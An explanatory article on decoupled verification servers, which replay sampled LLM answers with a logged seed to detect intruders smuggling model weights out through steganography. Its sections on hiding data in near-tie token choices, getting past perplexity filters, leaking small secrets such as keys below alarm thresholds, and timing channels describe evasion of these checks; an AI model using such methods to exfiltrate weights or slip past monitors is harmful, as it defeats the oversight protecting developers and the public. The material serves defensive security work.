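# Decoupled verification servers: auditing language-model outputs on separate hardware

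## How language models are served, and how weights could leave in their answers

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. A company that sells access to a model usually keeps the weights on its own servers and sends customers only the text. Inference means running a trained model. The serving path is the series of machines and steps that a request passes through before the customer gets an answer.

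A decoupled verification server is an isolated machine, separate from those that serve customers. It re-runs a random sample of past answers on a trusted copy of the model and compares the results with what customers received. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposed the design to catch an intruder who controls the serving machines and smuggles the weights out inside ordinary answers. The same comparison can also reveal bugs and swapped models. Re-running an answer can expose the theft because of how a model picks its words.

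### From scores to one chosen token

Models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, the vocabulary. One common vocabulary has 100,277 entries. At each position in an answer the model computes a score for every entry, called a logit, and a formula known as softmax turns the logits z into probabilities p:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of token is. For example, if a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at T = 1 are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The first token's probability rises to 86.7% at T = 0.5 and falls to 50.6% at T = 2. As T approaches zero, it approaches 100%. Many systems also discard the least likely tokens before choosing.

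The software then uses a random number to pick one token. It computes this number by hashing a starting number, the sampling seed, together with the token's position in the answer. Each position gets its own number, and anyone who has the seed can compute the same numbers again.

Rinberg and colleagues describe two ways to use random numbers to choose a token from the probabilities. The inverse probability transform, which the Hugging Face and Ollama software uses, lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, draws one random number u, and selects the token whose segment contains u. In the toy case at T = 1, the first token covers 0 to 0.665 and the second covers 0.665 to 0.910, so u = 0.70 selects the second. The Gumbel-max trick, which the popular open-source serving program vLLM uses, adds a separate random offset to the logarithm of each token's probability and selects the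 token with the largest total. In the toy case, the logarithms are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. Offsets of 0.3, 1.9 and −0.4 give totals of −0.11, 0.49 and −2.81, so this method also selects the second token.

Over many seeds, both methods choose each token in proportion to its probability. With a fixed seed, each method should in theory choose the same token every time. In practice, hardware adds small numerical errors that occasionally change the choice when it is close.

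### Prefill and decode

Inference runs in two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in one parallel pass. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. Decode uses the hardware inefficiently because the chip has to reload the key-value cache (a store of intermediate results for all the earlier text) for every new token. Memory traffic therefore limits the speed of decode, and the arithmetic units sit idle. Rinberg and colleagues put prefill throughput at typically 3 to 10 times that of decode.

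A checker can run any existing answer through prefill, regardless of its source, because all of its tokens are already known. This gives the model's probabilities at every position in one pass, without decoding.

### Caps on outbound data

The main worry in Anthropic's security report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) is that someone who stole a model's weights could run it on outside hardware, beyond the company's monitoring and safeguards. Weight theft differs from distillation, where a rival trains a new model to imitate an existing model's answers. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) notes that such imitations usually perform much worse than the original. The paper considers an attacker who has already broken into the server and wants to copy the weights themselves.

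The file's size makes it harder to steal. An egress limit caps how much data may leave the secure environment in a given time, whatever method an intruder uses. If the limit is 10 GB, an intruder cannot take out a 1,000 GB file in that time. Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" in May 2025 and described them as more experimental than its other new measures. The company said the work had forced it to learn how data flows out of its systems. It expected the limits to eventually become low enough that stealing weights before detection would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise compromised a good deal of its systems. It also saw the limits as a step towards air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside.

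Anthropic gave no figure for the cap then, and there is none in the public version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, as updated on 19 October 2026, which has redactions partly to avoid informing attackers. The roadmap shows some progress on isolation. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, but by October it had built prototype environments and planned to deploy isolated inference systems "in the near future". It had also started using an early version of inference verification on its production systems to confirm which weights an answer came from.

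A company can tightly limit most outbound channels, such as staff logins and system logs, because they need little bandwidth. The limit on answers to customers has to be looser, because sending them is the company's business. Rinberg and colleagues describe data centres moving hundreds of gigabytes a day. If the weights take up 1 TB (1,000 GB) and the cap must be 800 GB a day to serve customers, an intruder who could fill the whole allowance with weights would finish in 1.25 days (1,000 / 800).

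### How slow is slow enough

Filling the whole allowance is the worst case. Brown and colleagues give a simple formula for the general one:

days to steal the model = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

M is the size of the weights, and c is the fraction of that size left after the thief compresses them. E is the data sent to each user per day, N is the number of accounts the thief controls, and s is the share of those users' output that can carry hidden data. An egress limit restricts E × N. Content checks on answers and a verification server both reduce s.

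Slowing a theft gives the defender more chances to notice it. If the defender has a fixed probability p of noticing the intruder on any given day, the theft succeeds with probability (1 − p) raised to the number of days. With an illustrative p of 1%, a theft that takes 1.25 days succeeds almost 99% of the time, and one that takes 200 days succeeds about 13% of the time. The real chance of detection surely varies from day to day, but a longer theft is still more likely to be noticed.

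Rinberg and colleagues sort thefts by speed:

- A fast theft is over before any person can step in, for instance because 10,000 compromised servers each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights.
- An intermediate theft takes days or weeks, long enough for an incident-response team to notice and perhaps stop it.
- A slow theft takes months or years, by which time the model may no longer be worth having.

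Verification is meant to force a thief to choose between getting caught and stealing the weights slowly. For a 1 TB model and 1,000 GB of daily traffic, the estimated time needed for an undetected theft rises from about one day to more than 200 days with verification.

These timings assume that the thief takes the weights at full size, so they may overstate how long a theft would take. Brown and colleagues compressed a model of 1.5 billion parameters about 16-fold and then, with some further training, restored it to within 1.6% of its original accuracy on a standard knowledge test. Companies already compress models to run them cheaply, but a thief can compress them further because a stolen copy does not have to run in its compressed form. With 16-fold compression, 1.25 days becomes under two hours and 200 days becomes less than two weeks, which moves a slow theft into the intermediate range.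 This evidence comes from small models, but Brown and colleagues found signs that bigger ones compress more easily, so it would be unwise to assume that the effect disappears as models grow.

How much delay a company needs also depends on who is attacking. A 2024 framework from RAND, the American research organisation, grades the security of model weights in five levels, which Rinberg and colleagues summarise as follows:

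- SL1 can likely thwart amateurs.
- SL2 can likely thwart most opportunistic attacks by professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target.
- SL3 can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
- SL4 can likely thwart most standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions.
- SL5 could plausibly thwart most of the operations to which those institutions give top priority.

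Rinberg and colleagues present verification as a way to get from SL3 to SL4 and as groundwork for SL5. An intruder who already runs code on the serving machines is a strong opponent, probably stronger than those Anthropic set out to stop in 2025, because its ASL-3 standard excludes nation-state attackers and sophisticated insiders. ASL and SL are different scales.

### Compressing answers to tighten the cap

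If the cap has to leave room for customers' text, one remedy is to compress the text. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) studied how far this can go when the receiver has a weaker language model.

Their most dependable method compresses text without losing information. Sender and receiver share a model, and arithmetic coding uses fewer bits for tokens to which the model assigns a higher probability. In the toy example above, the 66.5% token would take about 0.6 bits and the 9% token about 3.5. On real chat logs, an off-the-shelf model compressed the text to 0.18 of its nominal size, which is the number of bits needed to identify each token without any prediction. Small add-on modules tuned to the conversation's topic reduced that to 0.09, or 0.10 when software had to guess the topic from the prompt. If the 800 GB in the earlier example were nominal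 size, a cap of 80 GB a day would be enough, and stealing 1 TB would take 12.5 days. Compressing the weights 16-fold would cut that to about 19 hours.

Shortening the text itself saves more. On competition mathematics problems, asking the model for a terse rewrite took the ratio from 0.073 to 0.039.

The most radical scheme sends hardly any text. A small model on the receiving side drafts an answer and generates ten yes/no questions about it. The large model inside the data centre answers each question with one bit, and the small model revises its draft. Rinberg and colleagues tested this with two Claude models, Haiku as the small one and Opus as the large one, on problems that Haiku got wrong and Opus got right. Haiku then solved 23% of the grade-school mathematics problems and 72% of the number theory problems, though there were only 12 number theory problems.

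The ten bits contributed less than those figures suggest. When Haiku answered its own questions, with no help from Opus, it still recovered 19% and 67%. The benefit of using Opus was clearer on geometry (37% with Opus, 28% without), but Haiku did better alone on the AIME mathematics competition. Opus also had the correct solution when it answered, which a deployed model would not have. All the tasks had checkable answers, so nobody knows how well the scheme would work on advice or essays.

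The paper sketches an arrangement in which the most capable model may send only such yes/no bits, to a weaker gateway model that writes the full text. The idea is interesting for a model too dangerous to serve normally. For an ordinary commercial service, the lossless method looks like the realistic gain, but it requires sender and receiver to compute identical probabilities, and numerical noise can make them differ.

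### Data hidden in ordinary text

An intruder who pasted raw weights into answers would soon attract attention. They could instead use steganography, which means hiding a message inside something that looks innocent. The intruder would encode the weights in the answers, and an accomplice who knows the scheme would decode them. The accomplice could be a customer, or pose as many customers, and read the answers to their own requests.

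Language leaves room for steganography because at many points in a sentence several next tokens would be equally unremarkable. The amount of data that can be hidden is limited by the text's entropy, meaning its average unpredictability in bits, and Rinberg and colleagues note that published schemes for language models come close to that limit. The lossless compression results suggest that the limit is around a tenth of the nominal bits. Compression removes the predictable nine tenths, which a thief who wants to look ordinary could not have used anyway. So the two delays do not multiply. If a company compresses its answers and tightens the cap to match, a thief using steganography can still send nearly as much as before.

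The obvious defence is to filter the text. A pattern filter flags suspicious features, such as long strings of digits, but an intruder gets past it by writing the same data in another form. A perplexity filter, which flags answers whose perplexity is above some threshold, is somewhat better. Perplexity measures how badly a reference model predicts a text. If every token had a probability of one quarter, the perplexity would be 4, and gibberish scores far higher. The filter stops crude encodings, but an intruder who picks only among plausible tokens keeps the perplexity low.

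A better filter of the same kind would not guarantee catching hidden data. Hopper, Langford and von Ahn proved in 2002 that, if ordinary cryptography is possible, for any efficient filter there is a way to hide data that the filter flags hardly more often than it flags honest text. The scheme in the proof may be too slow to use, so the theorem does not show that every filter fails in practice, but it is a reason not to rely on reading the answers alone.

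Someone with the sampling seed and a trusted copy of the model can check whether the model would have written a given text using the random numbers from that seed, while a perplexity filter can only check whether the model might have written it. In the toy example, u = 0.70 selects the second token. The first token is nearly three times as probable and would pass any perplexity filter, but an honest server with that seed would not have sent it.

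## How a decoupled verification server is built

To repeat a model's choices, a checker needs the prompt, the answer, the seed and a copy of the right model. The company has to collect these while it serves the request and keep them where an intruder on the serving machines cannot change them.

### The path of one request

A customer's prompt first reaches the API server, the gateway between outside users and the machines that hold the model. The API server passes the prompt and a sampling seed to an inference server, which runs prefill and decode and returns an answer. The API server then sends the answer to the customer and writes a record to the inference log. The record contains the prompt, the answer, the seed, and references to the exact model release and code version. It must also include or point to the temperature and any rule for discarding unlikely tokens, because a checker needs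 those settings too.

If the inference server kept the log, an intruder who controlled it could record the answer the model would have written and send the customer something else. In Rinberg and colleagues' design, an answer can leave only if it matches an incoming request, so the intruder cannot send unrequested messages. An outside accomplice must therefore make requests to receive anything, and the company can investigate the accounts that make them.

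Later, a private random draw selects some of the records. The draw must be unpredictable, because an intruder who knew which answers the company would check could hide data in the others. For each selected record, the verification server loads its own trusted copy of the model release and runs the prompt and answer through prefill. It then uses the logged seed to work out which token the trusted model would have chosen at each position, and compares that token with the one the customer received.

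A token that differs counts as a mismatch. A single mismatch proves little, because honest servers produce them too. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, replayed honest answers from four open models. They found at least one mismatch in 41% to 87% of the answers, depending on the model.

The verification server gives each token a suspicion score, and the company pools the scores by a larger unit, such as an account or a chip, before it raises an alarm. The best unit depends on how the attacker works. Pooling by account works well against an accomplice who sends many requests from one account, but it could miss a leak spread thinly over thousands of accounts. Pooling by chip would work better if the attacker controls only a few machines. Rinberg and colleagues leave the choice to each company, because a defender cannot know in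 advance how an attacker will spread the data.

Large discrepancies go to the security team. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that the team start by slowing the accounts involved. They also suggest isolating any machine that repeatedly produces suspicious answers to examine its code and access logs. Staff may also contact the customer, who could have an unusual but legitimate use. If several systems raise flags at once, the team can compare accounts, chips and software versions to find a common source.

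These investigations could expose private conversations. To reduce that risk, the company can count suspicious tokens under a pseudonym for each account, change the pseudonyms regularly, and look more closely only when a count passes a set limit.

### What is separate and what has to match

The verification server differs from the serving path in its hardware, software, timing and staff. Customers do not wait for an audit, so the company can choose slower hardware that is easier to protect, even ordinary processors instead of AI chips. The software can be a short program that rarely changes, so alterations are easy to spot. After a break-in, the company could also restore a version of the code from before the intrusion.

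The check can run minutes or days after the answer has gone out. A separate team can run it, so an intruder who takes over one employee's account does not gain control of both systems. Rinberg and colleagues also raise the possibility of several verification servers, each run by an independent team.

The two sides still have to perform the same calculation:

| What has to match | What goes wrong if it differs |
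|---|---|
| Sampling seed | The checker uses different random numbers, so many honest tokens look wrong. |
| Sampler | The inverse probability transform and the Gumbel-max trick can choose different tokens from the same seed. |
| Temperature and filters | The checker chooses from different probabilities. |
| Tokenizer and prompt template | The checker splits or frames the text differently, so its model receives a different input. |
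| Model release | The checker computes different scores, as it also would if someone had swapped the served model. |

In the toy example, with the wrong seed, the server and the checker choose tokens independently and agree with probability 0.665² + 0.245² + 0.090², or about 51%. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues found that with the right seed and matching software, the two agreed on more than 98% of tokens for all four models.

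Small differences between samplers can also cause verification errors. Some programs, such as Ollama, draw their random numbers in sequence from a single stream. If Ollama's filter leaves only one candidate token, Ollama takes it without drawing a number. A checker that draws one anyway will use the wrong random numbers from then on. vLLM does not have this problem.

Speculative decoding is harder to match. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model accepts or rejects them, which often makes inference 1.5 to 2.5 times as fast. Some versions accept a draft token only if the large model would have chosen it, but others accept any draft token that is likely enough, which leaves more legitimate choices at each position and more room to hide data. The checker could narrow the choices by also replaying the draft model, but Rinberg and colleagues left that to future work and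 tested only ordinary decoding.

Different chips add numbers in different orders, so a verification server whose hardware differs from the inference server's will probably find more benign mismatches. Identical hardware would reduce these mismatches, but a flaw in the chip or its driver might then let an intruder into both systems.

### Checking after sending, or before

The previous paragraphs describe an off-path audit, in which the company checks an answer after sending it. An inline gate instead holds the answer until it passes the check. If the answer fails, the inference server has to generate it again. An audit can detect a leak and help the company stop the next one, but a gate can keep the suspicious answer from leaving. Rinberg and colleagues originally titled their paper *Verifying LLM Inference to Prevent Model Weight Exfiltration*, and later changed "Prevent" to "Detect", which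 fits the audit better.

A gate has to check every answer, because a thief can use any answer that goes unchecked. Chat services usually display text as the model writes it, but a gate would have to hold back the whole answer or release it in blocks, which makes the customer wait.

The bigger difficulty is that one answer gives little evidence. With the four models above, a gate that refused every answer containing a mismatch would refuse 41% to 87% of honest ones. A more tolerant gate would let small deviations through, and a patient thief could keep each deviation small enough to pass. An audit can instead add up weak evidence over many answers. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues developed a method that does this, updating its evidence only after each complete answer.

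A company could combine the two by auditing a sample of all traffic and gating only the accounts or machines that look suspicious. Rinberg and colleagues also propose limiting each user or chip according to how many suspicious tokens it produces. If a gate allows retries, the company should cap and record them, since each retry gives a compromised server another chance to find an answer that passes the check and carries data.

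### An earlier system that recorded and replayed programs

Computer scientists had already had to choose between checking a program as it runs and checking it elsewhere. *Decoupling Dynamic Program Analysis from Execution in Virtual Environments* (Chow, Garfinkel and Chen, 2008) describes Aftersight, a system built at the software company VMware. Aftersight ran a program inside a virtual machine (software that imitates a whole computer) and recorded everything that came in from outside, such as network data, keystrokes and the timing of interrupts. A second virtual machine used the recording to repeat the run, instruction by instruction, and carried out the slow security checks.

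In one test, running a check on memory writes inside the main program made a Linux kernel compilation take 2.48 times as long. With Aftersight, the main program only had to make the recording, which added 10.4% to the compilation time. But the warnings came late. When Chow and colleagues deliberately triggered a memory error, the second machine found it 0.86 seconds later. In a desktop session with a much slower analysis, the second machine ran 10 to 11 seconds behind on average and 35 seconds behind at worst, and caught up when the user paused.

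Aftersight could hold back a program's output until the check had caught up, as an inline gate does, or release the output and report problems as it found them, as an audit does. It could also store a recording for tests devised later. Chow and colleagues used stored recordings to find serious new bugs in Linux, Windows applications and VMware's server software. An AI company could likewise apply a better scoring method to old inference logs.

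Aftersight, however, looked for faults inside a faithful replay, whereas a verification server compares its replay with what the customer received. That comparison is harder with language models because even an honest replay does not match exactly. Aftersight also had to replay the entire run and could fall behind, while a company that audits a sample can choose how much to check.

### How much can leave before an alarm

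Any delay in an audit gives a thief time to get data out. A service that sends 1 TB of text a day sends about 42 GB an hour (1,000 / 24), so an audit that runs one hour behind cannot stop that 42 GB from leaving.

Suppose, for illustration, that a tenth of that volume can carry hidden data, and that the intruder controls every server and has accomplices who receive every answer. The intruder then gets about 4.2 GB in an hour, or 0.4% of a 1 TB model. If the intruder has compressed the weights 16-fold, as Brown and colleagues did with a small model, the file is only 62.5 GB, so an hour is enough to steal 6.7% of it and 15 hours is enough to steal it all. An hourly audit would leave time to respond in this extreme case, but a daily one might not.

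The full delay includes the time to transfer the log, run the checks, gather enough evidence and get a person to act. Gathering evidence can be quick on a busy service. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues' method raised an alarm after a median of 6 to 14 checked answers, depending on the model, when the attacker could not reconstruct the seeded choices.

If a company checked one answer in 10,000, it would have to serve 140,000 answers to make those 14 checks. A service that sends 1 TB a day, with an average answer of 2 KB, sends that many in about 24 seconds. Moving the records to the verification server and getting staff to respond would probably take much longer. The calculation again assumes that every answer carries hidden data. A thief who hides data in fewer answers, or hides less in each, gives the company less evidence per check.

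### Leaks outside the check

A matching replay shows that the answer follows from the logged prompt, the seed and the trusted model, but not that it was safe to send. If a model repeats private information from its training data, the trusted copy will repeat it too. If someone tampered with the weights before the company made its trusted copy, both copies contain the tampering. Distillation also passes the check, because the rival trains on the model's genuine answers.

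Verification can also fail to stop the theft of small secrets. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew the seed and changed tokens only where the two leading candidates were almost tied. On the model Qwen3-30B-A3B, this attacker could hide about 0.03 bits per token without triggering an alarm in any of 1,000 simulated runs of 250 answers. Each run contained roughly 70,000 tokens, enough to hide about 2,100 bits. Stealing the full weights at that rate would take a very long time, but a typical encryption key has only 256 bits. They conclude that verification "can limit the exfiltration channel but cannot remove it".

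A leaked key could matter a lot if the intruder has another way to take the weights. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of someone who copies an encrypted backup of the model and then needs only the key to open it. The verification server does not monitor backup systems or developer accounts, and it cannot stop someone from stealing a storage device. It also misses messages hidden in the timing of an answer, because the tokens are the same whether they arrive quickly or slowly. Companies need other defences against these threats, such as sending text at a steady pace, padding answers to standard lengths and giving staff short-lived credentials.

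Some services return the model's probabilities along with its text. Comparing tokens does not verify these probabilities, and they can help an accomplice decode a hidden message. The attacks that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested relied on them. In August 2026, Anthropic's interface had no field for them, OpenAI did not list them as a feature of GPT-5.6, and Google had marked them as deprecated for Gemini 3. Withholding the probabilities defeats the tested attacks, but a thief could still use a slower encoding that needs only the text.

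### Related proposals and current use

Other groups have proposed similar checks for different purposes. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes how to check what an entire data centre is doing. Its operators would commit to records of their computations in advance, and inspectors would recompute a random sample. This could reveal whether the machines were training a model or serving one, and whether they were running only approved models. The proposal therefore also covers operators who might break the rules themselves, whereas Rinberg and colleagues set out to protect a company from an intruder.

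RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes isolating the model and the whole serving operation, not just the checker, in a tightly partitioned facility with one-way data links. RAND argues that such a facility could be built with existing technology and recommends detailed design and prototyping. However, fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access would make it impractical for many services, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A separate verification server is much easier for a commercial company to adopt because it can leave the serving path largely unchanged.

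As of October 2026, no laboratory or vendor has published an account of running the complete design. Anthropic's early version of inference verification comes closest, but the company has not said what share of answers it checks, how isolated the checker is or what the checks have found. Rinberg and colleagues thank Jacob Lagerros for insights from implementing their scheme "in real-world settings", but do not describe those settings. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues, who include an Anthropic employee, report only experiments on open models. The published evidence that the method works therefore comes from tests with a few hundred prompts at a time, far fewer than a large commercial service handles.

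## Re-running a logged answer, and why it does not match exactly

Auditors cannot check a logged answer simply by having the trusted model write a fresh one from the same prompt and seed and comparing the two texts, because one different token changes the context for every token after it. Suppose the customer received "The cat sat beside the door" and the trusted copy writes "The cat sat on the mat". Their token choices differed only once, at "beside" and "on". After that, the two machines were continuing different sentences, so the difference between "door" and "mat" is no sign of tampering.

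A re-run of a long answer is very likely to diverge from the logged one. If two honest machines disagree on 1% of tokens, a newly generated answer diverges after 100 tokens on average. This happens even when the model makes no random choices and always picks its top-scoring token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab ran the same prompt through the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times this way and got 80 different texts.

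Comparing the logged answer with a freshly generated one would also help a thief. The comparison cannot verify any token after the first difference, so a thief could change one early token and hide data in all the later ones.

### Replay by prefill

The verification server therefore does not write its own answer. It picks a token at each position given the text the customer actually received up to that point. In full, the replay that Rinberg and colleagues describe has these steps:

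1. Load the model release, settings and seed named in the log.
2. Join the prompt and the served answer into one sequence of tokens.
3. Run the whole sequence through prefill once. This gives a set of logits after every token. The logits after the last prompt token apply to the first token of the answer, the logits after that token apply to the second, and so on.
4. At each position in the answer, turn the logits into probabilities, using the logged temperature and filters.
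5. Recompute the random numbers for that position from the seed, and pick a token with the same sampler that the inference server used.
6. Compare this token with the served one, and count a mismatch if they differ.
7. Divide the number of mismatches by the number of tokens in the answer.

The server can do steps 4 to 6 for all positions at once, because the token it picks at one position does not affect the others. The log should store the tokens as well as the text, since a tokenizer can often split the same text in more than one way.

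In the example, the replay produces "on" where the customer received "beside", which is one mismatch. For the next position, the replay gives the model "The cat sat beside", as the inference server did, and the model produces "the". The replay then gives it "The cat sat beside the", and it produces "door". The replay finds one mismatch in six words, no matter how different the sentence would have been with "on".

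Machine-learning researchers call this method teacher forcing. Because one mismatch does not cause others, the number of mismatches measures how often the server departed from the trusted model's choices. A thief who changes 50 tokens causes about 50 mismatches, wherever those tokens are in the answer.

### Why honest machines disagree

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each calculation, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004 and rounds it to 1,000. Adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

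Real inference is almost as crude. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format accurate to only two or three decimal digits. The chips usually keep more digits while adding, but they round the results before passing them on. A model does billions of additions for each token, and the small errors pass through its layers into the logits.

The order of the additions depends on the kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the chip. Kernels often divide the work differently depending on the size of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. Rinberg and colleagues call this the most common source of noise. The batch size varies with traffic, so a customer's answer can depend slightly on how many other people were using the service at that moment. A verification server that re-runs the answer an hour later will probably process it in a different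 batch.

Several other things can change the order. A server may process a long text in chunks or reuse stored results from an earlier request. It may split the model over several chips, which then add up their partial results. Different chips, drivers and software libraries also use different kernels.

Mixture-of-experts models may amplify small numerical errors. These models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. If two experts have nearly equal router scores, a tiny numerical change can send the token to a different expert, which may change the logits much more than rounding alone would. In some designs, each expert can take only a limited number of tokens, so the choice of expert can also depend on other customers' requests in the same batch.

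Most of this noise never changes a token. In the earlier toy example of the Gumbel-max trick, the second token won with a total of 0.49, against −0.11 for the first. The gap between the two highest totals is called the seeded margin, because the totals include random offsets that come from the seed. Here the margin is 0.60, so an error of 0.02 would not change the winner. If the first token's offset had been 0.89 instead of 0.3, its total would have been 0.48 and the margin only 0.01, so the same error could have changed the winner.

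The inverse probability transform has a similar weakness. Noise slightly moves the boundaries between the tokens' segments, so a random number close to a boundary can select the neighbouring token on the line instead. That token may have a very different meaning or probability.

### How often honest tokens differ

Karvonen and colleagues measured how much the machines affect how closely a replay matches the original answer. Three open models answered 2,000 prompts with up to 512 tokens each. The researchers varied the set-up that generated the answers but always replayed them using vLLM on a single H200, an Nvidia AI chip. They also introduced deliberate faults for comparison. The table shows the percentage of tokens that matched, rounded to whole numbers.

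| How the answers were produced | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same set-up as the replay | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Four H200 chips | 99 | 99 | 98 |
| One A100, an older Nvidia chip | 99 | 99 | 97 |
| Four A100 chips | 99 | 99 | 98 |
| Hugging Face software on an H200 | 99 | 99 | 95 |
| Fault: key-value cache stored in 8 bits | 97 | 97 | 96 |
| Fault: weights stored in 4 bits | 92 | 92 | 93 |
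| Fault: wrong seed | 76 | 79 | 85 |

According to the paper's main text, over 98% of tokens match. The two smaller models did match at that rate in every honest set-up, but Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, fell to 97% on the single A100 and 95% with the Hugging Face software. An honest server using that software would have matched less often than a server with a compressed cache. A company therefore cannot apply one acceptable match rate to every model and machine.

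Which differences count as honest is also a matter of judgement. Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face results for this model out of their main analysis because the deviations were as large as those from the compressed cache. They argue that users have to decide for themselves whether to accept such differences.

The bottom row shows that 76% to 85% of tokens matched even with the wrong seed, because many tokens are so predictable that almost any random number selects them. A match rate as high as 90% could therefore mean that something is badly wrong.

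Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues counted mismatches by answer as well as by token. They used prompts from real chatbot conversations, and each model wrote 250 honest answers of up to 512 tokens:

| Model | Type | Tokens that mismatched | Answers with at least one mismatch | Average mismatches per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Dense | 0.40% | 41.2% | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-32B | Dense | 0.55% | 79.2% | 2.46 |
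| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mixture of experts | 1.65% | 74.8% | 4.61 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | Mixture of experts | 1.75% | 87.2% | 5.54 |

Qwen3-32B is a dense model, meaning it uses all its weights for every token. Few of its tokens mismatched, but its answers were the longest, averaging about 447 tokens, so most of them contained at least one mismatch.

Some answers also have more mismatches than others. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, 25% of answers had none, compared with the roughly 1% expected if mismatches were scattered at random over answers of equal length. Differences in length explain part of this gap, and some answers probably contain more close choices than others. A checker that treated every token as an independent test would therefore miscalculate how unusual a cluster of mismatches is.

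The servers in this experiment handled one request at a time, so changes in batch size cannot explain the mismatches. A busy commercial service might have more mismatches.

The two mixture-of-experts models had roughly three to four times as many mismatched tokens as the dense ones. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues suspect that the router amplifies the noise, but they treat this as a hypothesis because the four models also differ in other ways. In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, however, the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B matched almost perfectly when the server and the checker had the same set-up, better than either dense model. The noise seems to depend on the combination of model, software and hardware, so a company has to measure it separately for each combination it runs.

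### Repeated answers from a commercial model

Outsiders cannot replay the answers of a closed commercial model because they do not have its weights. Rinberg and colleagues instead sent one prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed. They arranged the answers in a tree that branches wherever two answers first differ by a token. About 95% of the points in the tree had one continuation, about 5% had two, and 0.2% had more than two. When they repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B on a machine they controlled, 99.8% of the points had one continuation.

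They attribute the difference mainly to OpenAI's serving environment. This is plausible because a public service has changing traffic and many machines. But they could not inspect those machines, and the GPT-4o-mini figures come from a single prompt.

The 95% also does not mean that a replay would match 95% of GPT-4o-mini's tokens. Once an answer is alone on its branch, the branch cannot fork again, so all its remaining tokens count as points with one continuation. That makes the model look more consistent than it is. But a fork counts in full even if only one answer in 1,000 took the other path, which makes the model look less consistent. The experiment supports the claim that differences occur at a few particular points more strongly than it supports any mismatch rate.

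### Most mismatches are near-ties

In replay experiments, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues found that honest tokens mismatched more often when their seeded margin was small. When the margin was below about 0.04, between 10% and 40% of honest tokens mismatched, depending on the model. When it was above about 2.2, fewer than 0.1% did.

A mismatch at a near-tie is therefore weak evidence of tampering, while one at a wide margin is hard to explain by noise. The mismatch count in step 7 treats both the same, but a suspicion score can weight them differently.

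### Removing the noise

A company could instead try to make honest machines agree. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that when several tokens are nearly tied, the inference server could follow a fixed rule, such as choosing the alphabetically first one. They have not tested this, and with two candidates it seems only to change the gap between totals at which machines can disagree. Suppose the server treats two tokens as tied when their totals are less than 0.1 apart. The alphabetically first token then wins unless it trails by at least 0.1. Two machines will agree when the totals are equal, but they can disagree when that token trails by almost exactly 0.1.

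A more thorough solution is to make the calculation deterministic, so that the same input always gives the same output. Thinking Machines Lab did this in 2025 with batch-invariant kernels. An ordinary kernel divides the work differently depending on the batch size, to keep the whole chip in use. It may give each processing core a complete sum when the batch is large, but split one long sum among several cores when the batch is small and then add their partial results, which changes the order of the additions. A batch-invariant kernel divides each sum the same way whatever the batch size, but runs somewhat slower.

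Every operation that adds up many numbers has to follow this rule, including attention, in which the model combines information from all the earlier tokens. In replay by prefill, the verification server processes the whole answer at once, whereas the inference server generated it one token at a time. The results will match exactly only if the kernels also add in the same order in both cases.

According to Karvonen and colleagues, the Thinking Machines kernels give identical results as long as the model, inference software and chip type stay the same. The checker could then run the model once and test whether the logits or tokens match exactly.

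The blockchain company Eigen Labs says its commercial service works this way. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which is meant for users who do not trust the operator running the model. The company says its kernels add numbers in a fixed order whatever the batch size. Each request also specifies the GPU type, driver version, software package, seed and rules for choosing tokens. If someone disputes an answer, a group of verifiers re-runs the request and votes on whether the result matches the original byte for byte.

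These verifiers can generate the answer from scratch, because without noise an honest re-run does not diverge from the logged answer. Alves and colleagues say that a single honest verifier is enough to detect fraud.

### Why a company would still need the check

Even with deterministic kernels, an intruder who controls the inference server can let it calculate the right token and then send a different one. The company therefore still has to compare the tokens the server sent with those a trusted copy of the model would have chosen.

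However, the comparison would be much more useful, because every mismatch would point to tampering, a bug or a difference in set-up, and a thief could no longer pass off changed tokens as noise. An inline gate would also be more practical, because it could refuse every answer containing a mismatch without refusing legitimate ones. Customers would still have to wait for the check.

Exact agreement is harder across a company than on one machine. Karvonen and colleagues expect statistical checks to remain necessary because real services often use several types of GPU and custom software. A company could keep a matching verification server for each type of GPU, but it would have to update the production and verification servers together whenever it changed a driver or a kernel.

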